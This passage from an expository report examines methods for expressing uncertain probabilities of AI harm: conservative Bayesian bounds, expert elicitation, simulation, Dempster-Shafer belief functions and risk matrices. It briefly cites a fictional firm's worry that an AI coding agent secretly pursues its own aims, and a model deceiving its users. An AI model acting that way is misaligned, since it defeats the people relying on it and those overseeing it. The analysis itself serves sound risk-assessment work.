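If an expert has 5% doubt about a claim that the likelihood is at most 0.1%, the cap is about 5.1%, almost all of it from the doubt. Tightening the claim to 0.001% would reduce the cap only to 5.001%. To justify a cap of 1 in 1,000 this way, an expert would need 99.91% confidence that the likelihood is at most 1 in 10,000.

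In the running example, an assessor who is 95% sure that the harm's probability is at most 0.1% cannot yet reject the safeguard, because the expected loss could still be about $51 million and the safeguard costs $20 million. The cap falls below the break-even probability only if the assessor's doubt is less than 2%.

The method assumes that a flawed safety argument makes disaster certain only because the expert has said nothing about what happens if the argument fails. An assessor who can put an upper limit, w, on the probability of harm when the argument is wrong should include it. The cap then becomes (1 − x) × y + x × w. With w at 10%, the cap falls to about 0.6% and the company can reject the safeguard. Any w below about 38% would be enough, and the company may find it easier to defend such a limit than to raise its confidence in the argument from 95% to over 98%.

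Clean operation also weakens the pessimistic assumption, since a system that has worked even once cannot be certain to fail. Bishop and colleagues calculated the worst case for an expert whose claimed limit is 0.05%:

| Failure-free demands | 90% confident | 95% confident | 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.23% | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 0.088% | 0.057% |
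| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.052% | 0.050% |

The cap falls quickly, but however long the system runs, it never goes below the original claim of 0.05% unless the expert gives some probability to the system having no faults at all. If the expert is 95% confident in the claim and gives a 50% probability to the system having no faults, 1,000 demands without a failure bring the cap down to 0.019%. Bishop and colleagues thought an expert might reasonably believe this of a simple, formally verified system. The closest equivalent for an AI model is probably a claim that it lacks the dangerous capability altogether.

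All these figures depend on the demands representing real use and on every failure being detected. For a harm that might happen once after a release, it is also unclear what would count as a failure-free demand, and a year without a catastrophe is only one observation.

The method can go wrong even when there is plenty of data. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre, and that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. They extended conservative Bayesian inference to logs that record failures without their type, and showed that attempts to use such logs cautiously can still produce dangerously optimistic claims. They also describe a more encouraging use from earlier work, in which a developer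 releases vehicles in stages and uses the conservative bound after each stage to decide how far the next one goes.

Work on safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) has so far used simpler arithmetic. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. It distinguished the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for that claim. The part examined had seven components, all of which the conclusion needed. Reaching 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%.

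Under Bishop and colleagues' formula, that remaining 5% would make the upper bound on the failure probability at least 5%. This is a severe result for part of one argument about one hazard, although Barrett and colleagues point out that several different arguments for the same claim could do better than a single chain. They also doubt that assessors could reach 99.3% for judgements about future events.

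Companies that buy AI models have less evidence to work with. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a fictional robotics firm that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots, where the danger is that the agent secretly pursues its own aims. The firm would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which it could build into its own safety case, but developers do not currently provide one. The firm's value of x therefore has to cover a component that it cannot inspect.

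### Expert judgement

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probability judgements from experts. To get a range, an analyst typically asks each expert for a low value, a high value and a best guess, and then how sure they are that the truth lies between the low and high values. If an expert is 80% sure, they see a one-in-five chance that the truth is outside the range, so its ends are not lower and upper probabilities in the strict sense.

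In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round study with 272 experts in late 2025. Each expert spread probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. Assuming organisations and governments continued as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities.

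In the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported that its panel of experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, about one seventieth of that average. Different definitions explain much of the gap.

| | Delphi study | Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Institute's automated forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the probabilities | 272 AI experts | Expert panel | Four AI models |
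| What counts as a catastrophe | For example, over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to things like democracy | A "similar question" to the automated one | At least 10% of the world's population killed, with AI as the proximate cause |
| Probability by 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| Probability by 2050 | Not asked | 2% | 6% |

Ten per cent of the world's population is about 800 million people, so the automated forecasts' threshold is about 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths. The Delphi threshold can also be met without any deaths. An AI-assisted cyberattack that cost $101 billion would count as a catastrophe under Saeri and colleagues' definition but would fall far short of the Forecasting Research Institute's. Because the definitions differ, someone could consistently accept both sets of figures.

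An assessor should therefore not combine these figures into a range of "0.3% to 21.5%", since that range would describe no single event. It would be wide because the figures answer different questions, and new evidence about AI would not narrow it. The Delphi figures for different risks also cannot be summed, because the categories overlap. Help with a biological weapon, for example, could belong under either dangerous capabilities or weapons.

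Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the 21.5%, which is also easy to misread. It describes uncertainty about the panel's average, so it would shrink if they recruited more experts, even if those experts disagreed just as much. The envelope of the experts' answers, from the lowest to the highest, can only stay the same or widen as more experts join. With hundreds of experts it may come close to 0% to 100%, and then a single outlier sets each bound.

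None of these choices is neutral. Averaging hides disagreement, and it can also lose a belief the experts share, as in the previous section's example, where two experts both believed in independence but their average did not preserve it. It can even override a unanimous preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when people differ in both their probabilities and their values, no single probability distribution paired with a single set of values is sure to respect the choices on which they all agree. Keeping a set of the experts' distributions avoids this but gives a wide range. Dempster's and Yager's rules for combining evidence are further options. For a decision like the company's, it would help to report at least how many experts fall on each side of the break-even probability.

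The automated forecasts show the same problem on a small scale. The institute publishes the median of four AI models' probabilities, which is 6% for 2050, but the individual models range from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute argues that the models can be trusted because an AI model matched the best human forecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That benchmark can only score questions whose answers are known, so it is indirect evidence of how well the models forecast a catastrophe in 2050. Agreement among the models is also weaker evidence than agreement among four independent experts, since the models probably learned from much the same text.

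### Simulation from experts' estimates

Analysts can estimate the parts of a catastrophe separately instead of the probability of the whole. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this, mainly for cyberattacks, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds and the damage from a success. They first estimate these factors for attackers without AI help, then ask experts how the factors would change if a model reached a given score on a capability test. Because few people are experts in both AI and the relevant field, they also explore using AI models as estimators, after checking them against human experts.

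For each factor, an expert gives a most likely value and a confidence interval, and the analysts fit a probability distribution to those three numbers. A computer then draws one random value from each distribution, combines the values into an annual loss, and repeats this many times. Murray and colleagues call for results such as "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages", which a company can compare with the cost of a safeguard.

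The spread of the simulated losses includes the experts' stated uncertainty about each factor, the disagreement among experts, and some of the natural variation in outcomes. A 90% range also excludes a tenth of the simulated results by design. For both reasons, the company cannot treat the ends of that range as the lowest and highest losses that the evidence allows.

Much of what the spread leaves out is how the factors are connected. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose annual loss is the number of attackers times the attempts per attacker times the average damage per attempt. Experts give each factor a 90% range whose top is 10 times its bottom, the analyst fits lognormal curves (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), and the median loss is $5 million.

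| How the three factors vary | 90% range for annual loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | $0.7 million to $37 million | $10 million |
| Together, all high or all low | $0.16 million to $158 million | $45 million |

A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and stops the attacks is not worth buying if the factors are independent, but it is worth more than twice its price if they move together. Both simulations use the same expert answers, and the experts may never have been asked whether the factors are related. Some connection seems likely, since a more capable AI model could attract more attackers, let each of them make more attempts and increase the damage. Multiplying the ends of the intervals, as in the previous section, covers the second row's extremes but doesn't provide an estimate of expected loss.

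Bayesian networks represent how the probability of each event depends on others. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, which drew on 22 experts, describes them as one of two leading proposals for AI risk modelling, alongside scenario-based estimation like Murray and colleagues'. Simpler models often treat variables as independent or weakly related, whereas a network can make the success of a later stage of an attack depend on an earlier one. But a network needs many more numbers, which experts already struggle to supply. An analyst who cannot obtain them can at least run the simulation twice, once assuming independence and once assuming strong dependence, and report both results.

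The simulated spread also omits uncertainty about the choice of scenarios. Murray and colleagues select representative combinations of attacker, target and method, and do not claim that their approach covers diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. A deeper difficulty, described in *Dark Speculation* (2025), is that people cannot yet imagine some of the harms that frontier AI might cause, and a probability model can only cover events that someone can describe. An analyst could raise the upper end to allow for the missing scenarios, but nobody has data from which to calculate how much to add. The allowance would be another judgement, and the company would need to know how much of the upper bound came from it.

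## Belief and plausibility as separate scores for and against a hazard

Assessors can use Dempster-Shafer theory, also called evidence theory, to give a separate number for how much of an assessment rests on ignorance. Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes using it for AI risk, mainly because experts' probabilities for an AI catastrophe differ so widely.

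### A die with three hidden faces

Lohn introduces the theory with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, or about 17%. At most four faces could have a star, because two are blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6, or about 67%. If someone asked you for a probability, you might answer 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star.

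Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against it. Lohn records both in a triplet, [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], and in general

belief = C

plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

In ordinary probability, an 80% chance that a suspect is guilty leaves a 20% chance of innocence. Lohn's example is a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses someone of murder. Her evidence gives a triplet of [0.8, 0, 0.2], with 0.8 for guilt, 0 for innocence and 0.2 for neither, because the chance that she is unreliable is no reason to think the suspect innocent. Evidence about AI hazards is often like this. For example, a weak argument that a future model will deceive its users is not evidence that the model will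 be honest.

Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, credits the treatment of witnesses to Bishop George Hooper, who wrote in the seventeenth century. Arthur Dempster developed a theory of upper and lower probabilities for statistics in the 1960s. Shafer renamed the lower probabilities "degrees of belief" and set out the general theory in a 1976 book. According to Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to belief functions*, researchers have since applied the theory in medicine, defence, finance and climate change.

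When there are more than two outcomes, the assessor spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of outcomes, putting weight on a set when the evidence doesn't show how to divide it among the outcomes in that set. The belief in a claim is the total weight on sets in which every outcome makes the claim true, and its plausibility is the total weight on sets in which at least one outcome does.

For one assessor and one hazard, a triplet holds the same information as a probability range. The invented company's range of 0.1% to 10% becomes [0.001, 0.9, 0.099]. With several events, credal sets can express more than belief functions can. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, a long-standing critic of the theory, gives the example of three mutually exclusive events, one of which must happen and none of which has a probability above one half. Any two of them must then have a combined probability of at least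 one half, so the assessor would have to put a weight of 0.5 on each of the three pairs, but the weights can only add up to 1. Pearl's *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990) shows that the theory also cannot represent Walley's two events that each have a probability of one half and an unknown connection.

### Equal belief, unequal probability

Lohn applies the triplets to two groups of forecasters, one "concerned" about AI and one sceptical, who estimated the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Lohn gives their estimates as 25% and 0.1%. The original study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, had 22 participants, and its abstract gives 20% and 0.12%. By those figures, the concerned group's estimate is about 170 times the sceptical group's instead of 250 times, which makes no difference to Lohn's argument.

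To get from a triplet to a probability, Lohn ignores the ignorance and calculates C ÷ (C + N). Very different triplets can therefore have the same belief:

| | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] |
| Belief in catastrophe | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Plausibility of catastrophe | 50.05% | 99.85% |
| Probability by Lohn's formula | 0.1% | 25% |

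Lohn constructed these triplets, rather than eliciting them from the groups, to show that such a case is mathematically possible. If they were accurate, the groups would agree that there is almost no evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against one, which the skeptics would consider substantial and the concerned group almost non-existent. Arguing about how AI might kill everyone would then waste their time, and they should instead discuss the reasons for thinking that it won't.

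The groups' reasons suggest that their beliefs did differ. Lohn reports that the concerned group was swayed by the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while the skeptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Lohn infers a high C for the concerned group and a high N for the skeptics. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which may mean that the two groups handled ignorance differently, but Lohn says one would have to ask them. The two groups were much closer on a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. So the skeptics' doubts about a catastrophe by 2100 may be largely about timing, which a triplet for that date alone would not show.

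### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A is 15% confident of a catastrophe and expert B is 20% confident. Before combining them, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. Lohn works through three possibilities:

| Meaning of the remainder | Expert A | Expert B | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | [0.15, 0, 0.85] | [0.2, 0, 0.8] | Dempster's or Yager's rule | 0.32 | 1 |
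| Certainty against | [0.15, 0.85, 0] | [0.2, 0.8, 0] | Dempster's rule | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty against | [0.15, 0.85, 0] | [0.2, 0.8, 0] | Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty against, from experts who are 30% reliable | [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] | [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] | Dempster's rule | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty against, from experts who are 30% reliable | [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] | [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] | Yager's rule | 0.076 | 0.59 |

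If the remainder represents ignorance, the combined evidence supports a catastrophe unless both experts' evidence fails, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The belief in a catastrophe is therefore 0.32. Its plausibility is 1 because neither expert gave evidence against it.

If the remainder is certainty against, the experts partly contradict each other. Multiplying their scores gives

both for: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03

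both against: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

conflict: (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales the rest to add up to 1, so belief becomes 0.03 ÷ 0.71 = 0.042. No ignorance remains, so plausibility is the same. Yager's 1987 rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. *Normalization and the Representation of Nonmonotonic Knowledge in the Theory of Evidence* (Yager, 2013) describes both rules. They nearly agree when the experts admit a lot of ignorance, because then there is little conflict to reassign.

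Dempster's rule combines estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either. Lohn explains that both experts are independently giving evidence against a catastrophe, and that Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. This is right only if both experts started from even odds, so that their evidence lowered their estimates to 15% and 20%. If they had both started from 1%, their evidence would have raised their estimates, and Bayes' theorem would combine them into about 81%. Dempster's rule combines the concerned group's 25% and the skeptics' 0.1% into about 0.03%, if neither side assigns anything to ignorance. That is about a third of the skeptics' own figure, so including the concerned group would make a catastrophe look less likely.

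The rules also assume that the evidence is independent, as Shafer points out for Dempster's rule. If ten independent experts are each 15% certain of a catastrophe and otherwise ignorant, the combined belief is about 80%. If all ten formed their opinion by reading the same paper, it should still be 15%. Experts on AI risk tend to read the same papers. For shared evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes a geometric mean of the experts' scores and rescales the result. It turns the last pair of triplets in the table into [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. But if one expert reports no evidence at all against a hazard, pooling cancels everyone else's evidence against it, because anything multiplied by zero is zero.

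With Yager's rule, even the order in which the analyst combines the experts affects the result. Suppose a third expert has the same triplet as expert B, [0.2, 0.8, 0]. If the analyst combines A with B and then adds the third expert, the plausibility is 22%, but if A comes last, it is 18%.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh devised the best-known paradox for Dempster's rule. One doctor gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour. Another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The doctors agree only on the tumour, and their probabilities for it multiply to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and scales the 0.0001 up to 1, so the combined belief in a tumour is 100%, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule leaves the belief at 0.0001 and counts the rest as ignorance.

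Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the inputs for the paradox. The R Project's *Zadeh Example* describes Haenni's 2005 argument that the problem lies in Zadeh's model, in which each doctor gives no weight to the other's main diagnosis and so is certain that the other is wrong. A model in which at least one of the doctors is right gives a belief of 98% in "meningitis or concussion" and a plausibility of only 2% for the tumour. Discounting each doctor's reliability also works. If both are 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives a belief in the tumour of about 1%. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that such discounting is an ad hoc repair when analysts apply it only after seeing an absurd result.

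That seems a fair objection, since in medicine an analyst can recognise the absurd answer and go back to fix the model. With a novel AI hazard, few people would know which answers were absurd. *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013) proposes a stricter test, in which an analyst may combine two sources only if a single population could have produced both without any conflict. Two experts who give exact probabilities of 15% and 20% fail this test, because no population has two different shares of the same thing.

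### Pearl's objections

Lohn quotes Pearl's remark that belief functions (assignments of belief) "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But in the next sentence, Pearl says that the available methods for turning this evidence into decisions cannot use that richness, and that simpler methods compete with them.

Pearl's main objection is that belief measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, but a decision-maker usually wants the probability that the claim is true. An engineer repairing a circuit should replace the part that is probably faulty, even without proof.

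Belief scores can be counterintuitively low when evidence comes as "if-then" statements, as it often does in AI risk. Suppose an analyst is 90% certain that a model will be misused if its weights leak, and 70% certain that it will be misused if they do not. Intuitively, the overall certainty of misuse should be between 70% and 90%. The usual way of representing such statements in Dempster–Shafer theory gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, because the evidence proves misuse only if both statements hold. Pearl shows that a person who acted on such figures would pay for useless information, because learning whether the weights leak would raise the belief whatever the answer.

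The gap between belief and plausibility can also close without any new information that justifies closing it. In Pearl's example, one of three prisoners is guilty, each with probability 1/3. A jailer, asked to name an innocent prisoner other than prisoner 1, names prisoner 2. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how the jailer would choose. The probability that prisoner 1 is guilty could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives a belief and a plausibility of exactly 1/2, which suggests that no ignorance remains. This matters for Lohn's proposal, which would have policymakers read the gap as a measure of ignorance.

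Pearl did see a use for the theory in interpreting what people say. Someone who says they are "only 20% sure" that a claim is true usually expects the listener to become more confident of it. Lohn makes a similar point about experts who say "probability" when they mean belief. Pearl would treat "20% sure" as evidence that multiplies the odds of the claim by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25. This would raise the company's range of 0.1% to 10% to roughly 0.125% to 12.2%, without a new rule of combination.

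*Make evidence theory probabilistic again* (Xu, Yang and Wang, 2025) presents a new proof that Dempster's rule is inherently probabilistic and extends Bayes' rule. This result would counter the criticism that the rule is arbitrary, but an analyst would still have to make sure that the inputs suit it.

### Turning a triplet back into a probability

The company in the running example needs to know whether the probability of harm is above or below 2%, and the answer can depend on how it converts the triplet into a single probability. Lohn's formula, C ÷ (C + N), in effect assumes that the die's hidden faces have stars in the same proportion as the visible ones. Philippe Smets proposed another conversion, the pignistic transformation, named after the Latin word for a bet. *Practical Uses of Belief Functions* (2013) explains that Smets distinguished a level at which people hold beliefs from one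 at which they act on them. He thought people need ordinary probabilities only when they act. The transformation divides ignorance equally among the outcomes it covers, so for a single hazard the probability is C + I ÷ 2. For the die, this assumes that half of the hidden faces have stars, so the probability of a star is 5/12 instead of the 1/3 from Lohn's formula.

| Triplet | Lohn's formula | Pignistic probability |
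|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 100% | 62.5% |
| Skeptics: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.1% | 25.05% |
| Concerned group: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 25% | 49.95% |
| The company: [0.001, 0.9, 0.099] | 0.11% | 5.05% |

The skeptics and the concerned group differ by a factor of 250 under Lohn's formula and by a factor of two under Smets's. The choice of formula also determines whether the company should buy the $20 million safeguard. Lohn's formula gives an expected loss of about $1.1 million, which is too low to justify the purchase. Smets's pignistic probability, the average of the range's two ends, favours buying it.

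Both formulas have serious faults. Lohn's gives a hazard a probability of 100% whenever there is any evidence for it and none against it, even when the scores are [0.001, 0, 0.999]. The pignistic probability depends on how finely the analyst divides the outcomes. If the analyst splits "no catastrophe" into "minor harm" and "no harm", the ignorance in [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] is divided among three outcomes instead of two, and the probability of catastrophe drops from about 50% to 33%. Denœux's *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes the same flaw in an older rule that treats all outcomes as equally likely. An investor who follows that rule would buy a different stock after splitting one economic scenario according to whether there is life on Mars.

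Pearl's approach avoids both faults, but it requires a prior. If the company already thought the harm had a probability of 1%, a triplet of [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would leave it at almost exactly 1%. This is sensible, because a source with almost no information should barely change the estimate, but the company would then be acting on the prior and not on the triplet.

### Accuracy and policy

Lohn accepts that having several rules for combining evidence, with "strange and varied outcomes", is an important shortcoming, and says the right rule depends on how independent the sources are and why they conflict. Lohn thinks the people who assess AI risk already combine conflicting evidence without thinking enough about how they do it. Lohn allows that probability may sometimes be the best tool.

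Lohn also concedes that experts may score belief and plausibility less accurately than probability, because analysts have had more practice estimating probabilities and checking them against events. But it may be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claim is true. Lohn hopes there will never be enough AI catastrophes to find out which method is more accurate.

Analysts could test the scores on more ordinary events, but they would need to decide what counts as a good score. A forecaster is well calibrated if events rated 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, but one who always answers [0, 0, 1] can never be wrong, since every frequency lies between 0% and 100%. It is also unclear how an expert would choose the numbers. You can count the hidden faces of a die, but an expert has no comparable way to decide whether ignorance about AI is 0.5 or 0.998.

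Lohn recommends the scores mainly to help people think and talk about risk, and less for their accuracy. Lohn asks policymakers only to keep asking experts for probabilities, and to also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and, separately, how strong it is against it. These two added questions seem useful even to someone who rejects the rest of the theory, because the answers don't have to be numbers or be combined with a formula.

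Lohn writes that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may motivate more aggressive action, but offers no evidence that policymakers respond this way. Plausibility is high for any hazard that nobody has studied, so a policymaker who ranked hazards by plausibility would put an unstudied hazard above one that researchers had partly ruled out. That ranking might be a reasonable way to allocate research funding, but it is a poor way to choose which safeguards to buy. The scores could also encourage inaction, because a manager who wanted to save the $20 million could quote the belief of 0.1%, while a colleague who wanted the safeguard could quote the plausibility of 10% from the same triplet.

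## Showing ranges in risk matrices and risk registers

In most organisations, an assessor who estimates a hazard's likelihood at 0.1% to 10% has to record that range in a risk matrix or a risk register, which is a list of hazards with a score for each. Staff sort the register by score, colour the rows and spend their meetings on the red ones. A format for ranges therefore has to keep them visible after sorting.

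### A bar across several cells

The most direct method is to draw the hazard as a bar over every cell that its range reaches. On the five likelihood bands used in the invented example, the hazard looks like this:

| Likelihood category | Below 0.2% | 0.2% to 1% | 1% to 5% | 5% to 25% | Above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example hazard | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | |

The bar doesn't show the exact ends of the range. It fills the whole 5% to 25% cell although the upper probability is 10%, so a reader could take the highest expected loss to be $250 million instead of $100 million. It also fills a cell that starts at zero, which hides the lower probability of 0.1%. The assessor can fix both problems by printing the two probabilities beside the bar.

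If the severity is uncertain too, the bar becomes a rectangle, which can include combinations of probability and severity that the evidence excludes. Suppose the harm could cost $500 million or $2,000 million, and the evidence allows a probability of up to 10% for the smaller loss but only up to 1% for the larger. The highest expected loss is then $50 million. The top corner of the rectangle, however, pairs 10% with $2,000 million, which gives an expected loss of $200 million.

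Assessors can also give their answers as ranges from the start. Ellerby, McCulloch and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring how Component Factors and their Uncertainty Affect Judgements of Risk*, had raters draw an ellipse on the answer scale, wider if they were less sure. They argue that a form that allows only a single answer turns a rater's uncertainty into error. They analysed 38 security experts' ratings of how hard each step of an attack on a hypothetical government computer system would be. The widths of the ellipses helped explain the experts' overall ratings. For example, the availability of attack tools made a step seem easier, but less so when the expert was unsure whether such tools existed. Because the overall ratings came from the same experts, the analysis could not test whether the widths matched the system's real weaknesses.

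### Colours and rankings

The cells of a matrix are usually coloured, and a bar over four cells may cross green, yellow and red. Someone then has to decide the hazard's colour and rank in the register. Two obvious rules are to score the hazard by the middle of the bar or by its highest cell. The table applies both rules to the example and two other invented hazards, all with the same $1,000 million harm and $20 million safeguard.

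| Hazard | Range | Bands covered (1 to 5) | Score by middle | Score by highest | Position relative to the 2% break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 0.1% to 10% | 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 4 | Includes it |
| B | 0.5% to 1.5% | 2 to 3 | 2.5 | 3 | Entirely below |
| C | 6% to 10% | 4 | 4 | 4 | Entirely above |

If the assessor scores the example by the middle of its range, it ties with hazard B, for which the company should not buy the safeguard. If the assessor uses the highest cell, it ties with hazard C, for which the company clearly should. Either rule leaves a single number in the register, so a manager who reads only the register knows no more than if the assessor had picked one category.

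A better colouring rule compares each hazard's bar with the break-even probability, which is the threshold for action. The company could use one colour for bars entirely below it, another for bars entirely above it, and stripes for bars that cross it. This takes more work than colouring by cell because the break-even probability depends on the price of each safeguard.

Ranking is harder because ranges can overlap. Hazard C's expected loss is $60 million to $100 million and hazard B's is $5 million to $15 million, so C ranks above B. The example hazard's range runs from $1 million to $100 million and overlaps both. Unless the hazards share an unknown cause, as in the earlier example of two harms that both depend on a theft, the ranges don't justify placing it above or below either. A spreadsheet can't sort hazards that have no order, but it can hold the lowest and highest expected loss in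 separate columns. The example hazard comes last of the three when sorted by the lowest loss and ties for first when sorted by the highest. A hazard that moves that far between the two sorts probably deserves more investigation.

All assessors have to use the same rule, whichever it is. The British government's classified National Security Risk Assessment has a common rule for choosing scenarios. According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the department responsible for each risk must describe a "reasonable worst case", meaning a challenging but plausible version of it. Otherwise the assessment might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. A similar mismatch would occur if some assessors scored their bars by the middle and others by the top.

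### A category plus a rating of the knowledge behind it

Some formats keep the single category and add a judgement about its basis. The risk researcher Terje Aven proposes rating the strength of knowledge behind a probability as weak, medium or strong. Knowledge is weak if the assessment relies on strong simplifications, data are missing or unreliable, experts disagree, or nobody understands the phenomenon well. Any one of these is enough to make it weak, while strong knowledge has to do well on every relevant point.

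In the example, the assessor might enter "0.2% to 1%, weak knowledge". The manager would know not to rely on the category, but not that the probability could be as high as 10%, because the rating does not show which way the category might be wrong, or by how much. A hazard that might be only slightly more likely than its category would get the same entry. Nearly all novel hazards would also rate as weak, so the rating does little to tell them apart.

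Aven uses the knowledge rating in a rule for accepting risks. If a risk's probability is below the acceptable limit by only a small or moderate margin, the risk is unacceptable unless the knowledge is strong. Even a large margin is not enough if the knowledge is weak. If the company considered only the 0.2% to 1% category, it would reject the safeguard, but if its knowledge were weak, Aven's rule would stop it from accepting the risk on that basis. The knowledge rating can therefore change the decision, but only if the organisation has adopted a rule for using it.

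The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. Its likelihood terms represent probability ranges, such as 0% to 10% for "very unlikely" and 0% to 1% for "exceptionally unlikely". Its confidence terms run from very low to very high and depend on how good the evidence is and how much the experts agree. Unlike the categories of a matrix, the likelihood terms overlap, since anything exceptionally unlikely is also very unlikely.

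The overlap suits the example because its whole range falls within "very unlikely", so only the lower probability is lost. But the two scales can express the same evidence in different ways. One assessor might write "very unlikely, high confidence", because the evidence does exclude anything above 10%. Another might write "exceptionally unlikely, low confidence", because 1% or less seems the best guess but could easily be wrong. The first version keeps the 10%, which is the figure that matters for the safeguard, while the second replaces it with "low confidence". By IPCC convention, a likelihood term implies high or very high confidence unless the text states otherwise, which favours the first version. Either way, readers may attach their own numbers to the words.

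### The UK National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) is the public version of its classified risk assessment. It defines likelihood as the percentage chance that the reasonable worst case will happen at least once in the assessment period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts such as terrorism. The register converts this percentage to a score from 1 to 5. The top band starts at 25% because, according to the government, all the listed risks are relatively unlikely.

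Because the periods differ, an AI hazard with a steady 0.45% chance of causing harm each year would score 2 if the government classed it as an attack (a 0.9% chance over two years) and 3 if it classed it as an accident (a 2.2% chance over five years).

The register also matches its scores to the verbal scale that British intelligence analysts use, which has fewer divisions at low probabilities. "Remote chance" means 0% to 5% and covers the register's lowest three bands, while "highly unlikely" means 5% to 25%. The example would need four scores on the numerical scale but only these two terms on the verbal one.

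The UK government's guide to the 2026 edition shows each risk at a single point on the matrix, with no mark for a range of likelihoods, and describes uncertainty in the text. The guide gives a future pandemic a likelihood of 5% to 25% and a worst case in which half the population falls ill, and adds that the true proportion could be higher or lower. The 2025 edition describes variations on some of its scenarios, including wildfires and volcanic eruptions, but these concern how bad an event might be more than how likely it is. An assessor who put the example hazard on this matrix would have to choose one of four scores and could explain the choice only in the text.

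The 2025 edition of the register plots conventional attacks on infrastructure as a single entry at the average of multiple scenarios, and that average fell from a likelihood score of 4 to 3. An average of 3 could come from three scenarios that each score 3, or from two that score 2 and one that scores 5.

The government treats the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, and assesses it in a separate analysis with its own method. AI affects the matrix indirectly, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

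### Likelihood levels ten times apart

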